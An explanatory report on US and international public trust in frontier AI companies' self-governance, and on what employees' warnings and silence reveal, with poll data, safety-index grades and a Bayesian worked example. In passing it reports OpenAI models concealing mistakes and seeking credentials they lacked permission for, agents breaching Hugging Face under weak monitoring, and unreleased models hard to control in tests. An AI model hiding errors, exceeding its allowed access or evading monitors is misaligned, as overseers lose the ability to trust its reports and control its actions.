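# Public trust in AI companies' self-governance and employee speech as a check on it

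## What is self-governance by AI companies, and what can employees add?

Self-governance by an AI company means that the company writes its own safety rules, applies them and judges whether it has followed them, with no outside body able to overrule it. This matters most at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems, and report the results publicly. A safety claim is a statement that a model, a practice or the company as a whole meets some standard of safety. Because outsiders can check few of these claims and some employees can check many, those employees' freedom to raise concerns has become part of the debate over how far the public should believe AI companies.

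### What the companies decide

Companies usually publish the rules in a safety framework, which sets out the tests and safeguards a model needs as its capabilities grow. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the company's framework as voluntary. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 was the ninth since September 2023 and the fifth since February. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with a body of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Before version 3.0, the policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The argument is serious,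 but Anthropic itself decided whether it justified the change. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, had seven experts grade nine companies, lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) to meet requirements in California and the European Union, so its self-governance is no longer wholly voluntary. But the company still chooses much of the substance. It defines a severe harm as one that kills more than 50 people or costs more than $1 billion in a single incident. It also sets the tiers of dangerous capability, runs the tests, and decides whether a model has reached a new tier by "a holistic judgment" of the evidence. It "may" ask outside experts for their view. Google acknowledges in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026),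 which covers Google DeepMind's models, that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

This discretion does not always work in a company's favour. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the company's own "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, which required the company to add stronger safeguards. But OpenAI had also written the threshold and run the tests, so the public would have had the same grounds for believing the opposite result. A few weeks earlier, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that OpenAI was revising the framework that contains the threshold.

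Companies differ in who decides whether to release a model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination". The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for release relies heavily on competitors' models posing similar risks. GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, treats this requirement as extra oversight for special cases. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the leadership's power to override the group. Google gives the decision to "the appropriate governance function", without naming it.

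Companies' own researchers may use a new model for weeks or months before the public hears of it, and the rules for this period are looser. Google requires a finding that its safeguards against misuse are adequate before external release, but not before internal use. It does review "high-risk" internal uses, such as automating AI research, once a model shows certain abilities to speed up that research or evade human oversight. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed publicly, so the deadline depends on the company's own finding. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks exposed failures that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access,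 built new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access before publishing this account.

Companies also publish system cards, which report test results when a model comes out, and Anthropic adds a Risk Report every three to six months, with some passages redacted. The companies largely decide what these documents include and when they appear. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that on 16 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models had, among other things, concealed mistakes and looked for credentials they had no permission to use. The earliest dated from October 2025. An OpenAI research lead told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards and that the company was acting voluntarily. OpenAI has now set itself deadlines of six business days for clear cases and twelve for those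 that need a minor investigation, with a longer process for complex ones. OpenAI was arguably more open here than it had to be, but the industry as a whole was becoming less open, at least up to 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose about their models, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

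### Who can know what

Some people know much more than others about the testing behind a safety claim. Suppose a company called Calder announces that its new model "passed our safety tests". Calder's testers had put a set of questions about biological weapons to the model three times. On the first two runs, the model scored above Calder's danger threshold. Before the third, the team added safeguards and dropped a group of questions that some testers thought were badly written and others thought were the best in the set. The model then scored below the threshold.

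A user can read the announcement and try the model. They may learn that it refuses to answer a dangerous question today, but they cannot learn from using it how many runs there were, which questions Calder dropped, or what the model would do without its safeguards.

A regulator receives the reports the law requires and, where it has the power, can question Calder. But it starts from a summary that Calder wrote, and it has to know about the earlier runs before it can ask for them. Real frameworks leave much of the decision about what to report to the company. OpenAI, for example, decides for itself whether it must report an incident. Google says it "aims" to share information with governments if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

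A third-party evaluator, such as METR, that tests models or examines safety practices could put its own questions to Calder's model and might find that it is still dangerous. That is better evidence than anything the user has. But the evaluator has only the model version, time and documents that Calder provides, and it may never hear of the first two runs. Anthropic's policy describes a fuller review, in which reviewers without a financial interest in the company read a nearly complete Risk Report and publish their opinion of it and of Anthropic's redactions. The company calls this practice an experiment and commits to it only when the trust asks for a review, or when a report both covers a model able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research and omits information that an outside researcher would need.

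Employees of the same company have different access to information. The employee who ran Calder's tests knows about all three runs, the missing questions and the quarrel over them, while a colleague in sales may know no more than the user. Anthropic commits to showing the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to all staff with regular clearance. It expects those who see the full text to object if the public version leaves out too much.

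Even the tester's knowledge does not settle whether Calder's claim is fair, because the questions may really have been bad. Similarly, Google's framework allows the company to move an early-warning line after a model crosses it, if the company judges that the model is still far from the dangerous level. If an employee truthfully reported that managers had moved the line, an outsider would still have to find out whether the managers had good reason.

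*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a late 2025 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, goes further and argues that whistleblowers are probably the only way for the public and regulators to learn whether companies apply their voluntary standards. This is too strong, since OpenAI's account of its six incidents and Anthropic's plans for outside review offer other ways. But both depend on the company's consent, while an employee can disclose a fact the company would have preferred to keep private.

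### How employees speak

Employee speech means any expression of concern about risk by current or former staff, whether to a manager or to the public. It may convey new facts, a judgement about facts, or only alarm.

| Form | Who hears it | What it usually conveys |
|---|---|---|
| Normal internal argument | Colleagues and managers | A judgement, since the listeners often know the facts already |
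| Formal internal report | The officers, executives or board members whom the company names as recipients | Facts that may be new to senior people, often with a claim that someone broke a rule |
| Disclosure to an authority | A regulator or another public body | New facts, sometimes with documents; the public may hear nothing |
| Contact with an outside expert | A researcher or third-party evaluator | Technical facts, or a judgement that the employee wants someone to test |
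| Leak | A journalist, and then everyone | New facts, often without context or a named source |
| Public resignation | Everyone | A judgement, or alarm alone if the person feels bound to keep the details secret |
| Joint petition | The company's leaders and usually the public | A judgement, with the number of signatures as evidence of how many share it |

At Calder, a petition in which 200 employees called the tests inadequate would show the public that many insiders held that opinion. A leaked memo about the dropped questions would have only one person's authority behind it, but an outside biologist could read it and form her own view. A resignation letter that mentioned "grave concerns" without details would give her little to examine.

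Whistleblowing is a narrower term, meaning that an insider discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it. It covers formal reports, disclosures to an authority and many leaks, but not everyday disagreement. A journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers writes in Transformer that they usually raise a concern informally, often more than once, then try an official channel, and turn to the media only when both have failed. If that pattern holds at AI companies, outsiders hear mainly about disputes that the company failed to resolve, and they cannot tell how many others it settled well.

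The economist Albert Hirschman drew a distinction in 1970 that helps to sort these cases. People who see an organisation getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it by complaint or proposal, which he called voice. A tester who quietly takes a job elsewhere has chosen exit. Calder loses an objector, and outsiders learn very little, because people change jobs for many reasons. A public resignation combines exit and voice. The person who leaves can speak more freely about what has already happened but no longer sees what happens next. The public is in a weaker position than either employee. A customer can stop using Calder's model, but closing an account does not protect someone who fears that the model will help a stranger build a weapon.

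### When speech becomes a check

Employee speech can act as a check on a company only if someone can act on it. An accountability channel here has three steps: information reaches someone, that person can demand an answer, and consequences can follow. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, similarly defines accountability as a relationship between an actor that must explain its conduct and a "forum" that can question and judge it. The forum may be a superior, a journalist, a court or a parliament. Consequences must be possible, but they need not occur or come from the forum itself. Bovens does not count transparency alone as accountability, because a company can publish a great deal without any particular body examining it.

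In Bovens's scheme, the actor informs the forum about its own conduct. When the company says nothing or leaves things out, employees can supply the missing information. Their speech cannot by itself compel an answer or impose a penalty, and whether either follows depends more on who hears the information than on how good it is. If Calder's tester goes to a newspaper, a reporter can ask about the dropped questions, but Calder can decline to comment. The likely result is then bad publicity, which Bovens would accept as a consequence. A regulator with legal powers could require Calder to hand over the records.

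Internal channels can contain all three steps and still do little for outsiders. Fried and Sabin report that any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected incident, and one who thinks the public should know about it but is overruled can take the matter to senior leadership, so the decision stays inside the company. Anthropic commits to investigating reports that it has broken its own policy and to updating its board on them quarterly. If a report proves true and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic says it will promptly notify the board and "may" notify the public. An employee could therefore use that channel successfully while the public continued to read the original safety claim. Anthropic itself regards self-governance as second best, and writes in the same policy that outside parties should probably decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

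Some people want the public to be confident that AI company employees can speak freely, because a safety claim deserves more trust when people who know the facts could contradict it without losing their jobs. If employees cannot speak freely, outsiders cannot tell whether those who stay silent have no objections or are afraid to raise them.

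## How much does the public trust AI companies, and on what grounds?

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies. From 24 to 27 September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked 1,202 US adults how much they trusted the leaders of those companies, and 3% answered "a lot", 21% "some", 29% "not so much" and 45% none at all (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it.

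Some of the distrust may be a reaction to recent news. Quinnipiac polled people after a summer of security breaches, including the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and several of the autumn polls also followed an AI employee's public resignation in September. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) notes that Quinnipiac published its results a day after President Trump announced that the AI industry would police itself. Executives had promised him voluntary measures, including third-party safety assessments and stricter internal controls. But the interviews ended before the announcement, so the 74% with little or no trust were not reacting to that deal.

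### Trust in whom, and to do what

Quinnipiac asked about trust in the leaders without specifying what they would be trusted to do. *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) reports whom Americans trust to make decisions about how to develop and use AI. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic in November and December 2025, and 15% said they trusted AI companies to make these decisions. The federal government and international bodies each got 20%, state and local government 19%, and independent experts 43%. Although an AI company paid for the survey, the result is unfavorable to AI companies.

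Young adults also have little trust in individual executives. A CNBC poll asked just over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine people they trusted "to act responsibly on AI." Wilkins (2026) reports in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* that 35% trusted Microsoft's Satya Nadella, the highest share for anyone on the list, and that 69% did not trust OpenAI's Sam Altman.

Trust in AI products is separate from trust in the companies that make them, and survey answers about it depend heavily on wording. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked how much of the time people could trust information generated by AI. 21% chose "almost all" or "most" of the time, 49% chose "only some" and 27% "hardly ever". When Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) offered the statement "I trust AI tools to give me accurate information", 45% agreed. Someone who trusts a chatbot some of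 the time could reasonably answer "only some" to Quinnipiac and still agree with Verasight's statement. Neither answer is much evidence of whether that person trusts the company behind the chatbot. People also use tools they doubt. Of the respondents who had heard of at least one AI tool, 72% had used one in the previous month.

Polls seldom ask whether people believe a particular safety claim, but Verasight did in June 2026. That month, according to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its public release, citing national security. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) presents its survey of 1,690 adults, conducted on 18 and 19 June, as a response to the dispute between the company and the government over a new model's safety. Asked whom they trusted more "to determine whether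 the model is safe", 30% picked the government, 14% picked Anthropic, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

Most respondents declined to choose, so this doesn't mean that 86% of people rejected Anthropic's judgement. Declining was a sensible answer from people who had seen neither side's evidence. If Verasight had left out that option, many of them would have had to take a side. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of general attitudes to AI and shows how much a middle option matters. In a recent Pew Research Center survey, 37% chose it. All five surveys still had more negative answers than positive ones. Quinnipiac's trust question had no middle answer, so its 74% probably includes some people with weak opinions, although the 45% who chose "none at all" were not undecided.

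Public trust in government is not high either. Fewer than half of US adults trust information from government agencies, according to AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026). In another AP-NORC poll, covered in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Yet about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure AI stays under human control.

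In the same poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, likewise describes a public that wants to slow AI but not stop it. Given four options, 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. These figures are weak evidence about trust, because a person could favour either course while thinking AI companies are honest.

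Surveys in other countries find similar distrust, though they measure slightly different things. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five are not fans. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes surveys in Europe and the United States in which people distrust both the technology and the executives promoting it. The largest recent international study, by Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with the consultancy KPMG, surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries around the start of 2025 and found that about 46% were willing to trust AI systems. That figure measures trust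 in products rather than companies, and it is old for this field.

Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) draws on daily surveys in more than 40 countries that ask whether people trust each AI brand "to do the right thing". This wording comes closer to measuring trust in a company, but respondents have to decide what "the right thing" means. One person may take it to mean giving accurate answers, while another may take it to mean handling a dangerous model safely.

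### Who should do the checking

Americans agree much more about outside checks than about whom to trust. In Verasight's June survey, 89% supported making companies publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems, and 89% supported review by third-party evaluators before release. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup survey that let people name more than one suitable tester. Independent experts were named by 72%, the government by 48% and the companies themselves by 37%. Only 16% thought each company should be allowed to write its own rules, which is roughly the arrangement frontier AI companies have had. When Just Capital (2026) asked 1,000 adults in August who should oversee AI, 18% chose a coalition of companies, rising to 29% among people who use AI daily.

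People who distrust the government can still want it to check AI companies. They don't have to think it especially wise or honest, as long as its interests differ from the companies' and it can see the evidence. Verasight's respondents preferred the government to have the final say in safety disputes by 49% to 15%, even though the option favouring companies included the reason that they "understand the technology better than regulators".

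Support is probably less firm than these majorities suggest. A question about "independent safety standards" doesn't mention an agency, a cost to the respondent or a possible delay to new models. Quinnipiac's wording is better than most because it includes slower development as a trade-off. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) presented 1,007 likely voters with competing approaches to oversight and varied the wording, and the majority still favoured safety measures over both a ban and leaving companies alone.

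Pollsters have paid less attention to employees who report AI risks. The closest figures come from a Marist poll commissioned by Whistleblower Network News, a publication about whistleblowing. It found that 81% of likely voters thought stronger laws to protect employees who report corporate fraud should be a priority for Congress, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *NWC Launches Congressional Survey on the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The centre uses this result to argue for a bill on AI whistleblowers. But fraud is already illegal, and most people know roughly what it is. An employee of an AI company may want to report a decision that is risky but lawful, and support for protecting people who report fraud might not extend to that employee.

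### What would make trust well placed

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, a 1995 paper by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, gives the standard account of trust in organisations. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control that party. People differ in how readily they trust anyone, but they also look for ability, benevolence and integrity in the other party. Ability is competence in the relevant field, benevolence is a wish to do good to the truster apart from any profit in it, and integrity is adherence to principles the truster finds acceptable.

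Suppose an imaginary company, Calder, says its new model "passed our safety tests". Trusting Calder's ability means believing that its biologists and engineers can write questions that would expose a dangerous model. Trusting its benevolence means believing that it would give up sales by holding the model back to protect people who are mostly strangers to it. Trusting its integrity means believing that it would keep to its own threshold after a bad result and disclose any failed runs. Even if Calder employed the best testers in the world and they sincerely wanted to protect the public, it could still mislead people if a manager dropped the test questions most likely to reveal a problem.

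The polls suggest that Americans doubt AI companies' motives more than their skill. When Verasight asked about the regulations that AI companies have proposed for their own industry, 43% of respondents thought the proposals mainly served the companies, 9% thought they mainly protected the public, and 15% saw both motives equally. *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026) similarly reports that most voters do not trust AI leaders to decide in society's best interests. Some of this distrust is probably a general suspicion of business. Among Verasight's respondents, 37% thought AI companies do more harm than good and 27% thought the reverse, but 51% thought social media companies do more harm than good, and 75% thought so of tobacco companies.

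In remarks that Willison (2026) reproduced in August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traced the public's distrust back decades. He rejected a cheerful marketing campaign as the answer and said that "actually curing cancer" would work. A cure would be impressive evidence of a company's ability, and perhaps of its benevolence. But it would do little to settle whether the company had reported all its safety tests, since a company can make an effective drug and still hide its side effects.

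In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in later talks, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people should aim to trust the trustworthy and refuse trust to the untrustworthy, rather than simply to trust more. To do so they need evidence they can assess, which large amounts of published information may not provide. If Calder's tests were sound, people who disbelieve the company are mistaken and may forgo a useful model, but the 24% who have some trust in AI leaders are mistaken if the third run was rigged. A poll cannot show which group is right, because it only records what people believe.

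Experience with a product can make this worse. Researchers at Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 US adults in July 2026, and one of them, Katherine Ognyanova, concludes in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) that using AI seems to raise confidence considerably faster than knowledge. Similarly, in Anthropic's survey, people who used AI every day both at work and at home trusted every institution on the list more, including AI companies. Daily use may give them good reason to trust the tool with a spreadsheet, but it would teach them nothing about Calder's first two runs. These users still wanted government involvement in AI about as often as everyone else (74% against 71%).

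### Whether outside confirmation changes belief

People say they want independent checks, but whether a check would change what they believe is a separate question, which experiments can test directly. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed another 302 about labels showing that an AI system had passed an audit. The labels significantly raised people's trust in the system and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. This is encouraging for auditors but a problem under O'Neill's standard, because a label would presumably raise trust even if the audit was poor.

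Who is speaking may matter as well. Verasight told half its sample that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, and told the other half only that "a Senator" had. Support was 64% with the name and 69% without it. With about 845 people in each half, the five-point gap is barely larger than chance alone would produce, and the question was about a policy rather than a safety claim.

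The same design would suit Calder's announcement. One group would read the announcement alone, another would also read a third-party evaluator's confirmation, and a third would read the tester's account of the missing questions. The researchers would also have to vary whether the tests were sound. Otherwise they would learn which messenger was most persuasive, but not whether the additions made readers' trust better placed.

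### The record behind the claims

Outsiders who cannot inspect the tests can still look at how a company has behaved. The *AI Safety Index* grades companies on the US school scale, from A+ to F. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, and each expert panelist graded the areas within their expertise. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score, where a B is 3.0. Four of the six areas appear below.

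| Company | Overall, summer 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | C- | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | C- | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | D- | F | D | F |
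| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F | D- | F |

"Existential safety" means preparation for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Every company did badly on it, including the three that did best on sharing information. The letter grades make some small differences look larger. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score 0.02 below the C+ cutoff, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. The experts were free to decide how to weigh the indicators within an area, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed.

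A more basic limit is that the experts worked mainly from public documents. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Calder could publish a detailed account of its third test run, leave out the first two, and earn a good grade for information sharing. Companies could fill gaps by answering a survey on topics such as their whistleblowing policies, but xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. A low grade can therefore mean poor safety or poor disclosure, and the institute admits that the two are hard to separate.

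The institute also has views of its own. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* says that the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates who are seriously worried about advanced AI. Mistral complained to Axios that the approach penalises companies that release their models' weights for others to adapt, and argued that independent scrutiny of open models is itself a check. These objections matter most for small differences in ranking, and do less to explain why even the leader, Anthropic, got a C+ from a panel that liked its transparency.

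The panel particularly criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for retreating from pledges to pause, which reviewers called "moving goalposts". The companies' reasons mostly concern their competitors, as in Anthropic's argument about less careful developers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* let the company relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Google's 2025 framework treated some safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, because they would do society little good unless every relevant developer adopted them.

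This account of risk may be correct, and a lone pause could well achieve little. But the companies could have foreseen competition when they made their pledges, and a promise to pause matters most when rivals are not pausing. In Mayer and his colleagues' terms, a company that changes course for these reasons might keep its claim to ability and benevolence but lose some of its claim to integrity. Anthropic at least explained its change publicly, which is better than leaving a pledge on its website and ignoring it. The institute wants the company to reverse the change.

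Newer promises have similar conditions. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the institute, each offer applies only if several well-resourced companies in different countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms they can all verify. Nobody has said what would trigger the pause or who would decide when it ended. Claims Journal reports that Amodei promised after the summer's breaches to slow development of the most advanced models. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether Anthropic has slowed down unless they know how fast it would otherwise have gone.

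Some commitments have been tested and kept. Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The refusal is stronger evidence of integrity than a published principle, since a company without the principle would have kept the money. But the evidence is mixed, because the index's reviewers criticised Anthropic's other military work, and the institute records that all four companies once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. The public could at least see that Anthropic lost the contract. When a company decides to release a model after a disputed test, the public usually sees nothing comparable, and the people who know about the dispute are employees.

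## What can outsiders learn from employees' warnings and from their silence?

Employees of AI companies rarely warn the public about anything, so on most days the only evidence outsiders get from them is silence. The case for giving those employees more freedom to speak depends largely on what that silence is worth. It has five steps:

1. Insiders see an AI company's risks before anyone else does.
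2. Outsiders cannot check the company's safety claims for themselves.
3. If insiders can speak safely, their silence is some evidence that nothing is badly wrong.
4. If they cannot speak safely, their silence is almost no evidence.
5. The public therefore needs to know whether they can.

AI employees have made similar arguments themselves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2024 open letter in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies, joined by other researchers, argued for "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else" and that their freedom to work on those risks with outside experts is "an essential safety mechanism". OpenAI had dismissed all three in October 2026, so they were also defending their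 own conduct, but their argument can be judged on its premises.

### What insiders see and outsiders can check

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face gives the first premise mixed support. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from twenty House Democrats. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

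The two employees had seen a weakness, but nobody at OpenAI saw the breach happen. The company learned of it a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also failed to act on several earlier signs, including an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June. So employees are well placed to notice weak tests, skipped steps and poor monitoring. But they may be no better than outsiders at noticing what a model does when nobody is watching it, and their silence about that shows only that they haven't noticed anything.

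Evidence from other companies also suggests that insiders have an advantage in uncovering wrongdoing, but that outsiders can uncover it too. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) cites a study by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales of frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees uncovered 17% of the frauds, more than financial regulators, auditors or the media did, but people other than employees uncovered most of them.

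The second premise is most plausible for unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones and have found them difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Customers cannot try those models. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes two outside researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who say that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Reassuring claims are just as hard to check. On the day the House Democrats' letter became news, OpenAI said that when it replayed the Hugging Face breach, its new monitors flagged it more than 30 hours ahead, but anyone without access to the monitors or the records has to take that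 on trust.

According to Korbak and colleagues, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. If OpenAI keeps the promise, evaluators could check much more for themselves, and the public would have less need to interpret employees' silence.

### When silence is evidence

"If that were true, I would have heard about it" can be a good reason to disbelieve a claim, but only if someone would have known, that person would have spoken, and the news would have reached you.

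What outsiders can learn from silence also depends on the reason for it. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, a study of how people reason from missing statements, suggests that a source often stays silent because a constraint, such as the need to be accurate, conflicts with what they want others to believe. When the constraint is accuracy, the silence suggests that what they wanted to say is false. At Calder, the imaginary company whose model passed its safety test only on the third run, a tester might be eager to expose a rigged test but unable to find one. Her silence would then be evidence in Calder's favour. But if she keeps quiet because she fears dismissal, outsiders can learn nothing about the test from her silence.

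Employees can also speak freely inside a company without the public hearing them, and outsiders then can't tell their warning from silence. The two OpenAI employees raised their concern with executives, and for months outsiders had no sign of it.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule turns these ideas into numbers. It is a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. You start with how likely something seemed beforehand, which statisticians call the prior. Then you ask how often this evidence would appear if the thing were true, and how often it would appear anyway. If *p* is the prior, *h* is how often the evidence appears when there is a hazard, and *n* is how often it appears when there is none, the revised probability is:

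*p* × *h* ÷ (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *n*)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI company is hiding a serious hazard. Where employees can speak safely, at least one warns the public in 80% of cases with such a hazard and, by mistake, in 10% of cases without one. Where the company punishes speech, those rates fall to 8% and 1%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

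It is easier to see what happens by counting. Out of 10,000 such companies, 1,000 would have a hazard and 9,000 would not.

| Conditions for employees | 1,000 hazardous companies | 9,000 harmless companies | Chance of a hazard after a warning | Chance of a hazard after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech is safe | 800 warnings, 200 silent | 900 warnings, 8,100 silent | 47% | 2.4% |
| Punishment deters everyone equally | 80 warnings, 920 silent | 90 warnings, 8,910 silent | 47% | 9.4% |
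| Punishment deters mistaken speakers more | 80 warnings, 920 silent | 18 warnings, 8,982 silent | 82% | 9.3% |

When employees can speak safely, those at 8,300 companies stay silent, and only 200 of these companies have a hazard. Silence therefore lowers an outsider's estimate of the chance of a hazard from 10% to about 2.4%. When companies punish speech, silence lowers the estimate only to about 9.4%, so outsiders learn almost nothing from it.

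A warning raises the chance that a company is hazardous to about 47%, with or without punishment. Punishment makes warnings a tenth as common at hazardous and harmless companies alike, so a hazardous company is still eight times as likely as a harmless one to produce a warning. Only that ratio affects how far a warning should change an outsider's opinion.

In the last row, punishment still cuts warnings to 8% in hazardous cases, but it discourages mistaken speakers more, so only 0.2% of harmless cases produce a warning. A warning now raises the chance of a hazard to about 82%, the highest in the table, but employees say nothing at 920 of the 1,000 hazardous companies. Punishment can therefore make warnings more believable while making silence nearly useless as evidence of safety. When employees can speak safely, however, 900 of their 1,700 warnings are false alarms that someone has to investigate.

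An outsider usually doesn't know which row applies. If the first two rows seem equally likely, silence lowers the chance of a hazard to about 6.2%. Learning which one is right could lower that estimate to 2.4% or raise it back to 9.4%, so the last step of the argument is sound, at least with these numbers.

That calculation assumes that hazardous and harmless companies are equally likely to punish speech, but hazardous ones may punish it more. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) suggests that workplaces with the worst harassment may also suppress reports of it most. In the extreme case, every hazardous AI company would punish speech and every harmless one would allow it. Silence would then raise the chance of a hazard very slightly, to 10.2%, and a warning would lower it to 8.2%, because most warnings would come from harmless companies. Real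 industries are unlikely to divide so neatly, but the example shows why a company with several public critics on its staff isn't necessarily more dangerous than one with none.

The rates also depend on what employees expect to happen to them, even if they are wrong. Korbak and colleagues say their dismissal has left former coworkers afraid and unsure what is allowed. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that OpenAI has responded to that claim and defends the dismissals. The company maintains that the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Even if OpenAI is right, the public can learn less from its remaining employees' silence if those employees now believe that speaking is dangerous.

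### Cheap talk and costly signals

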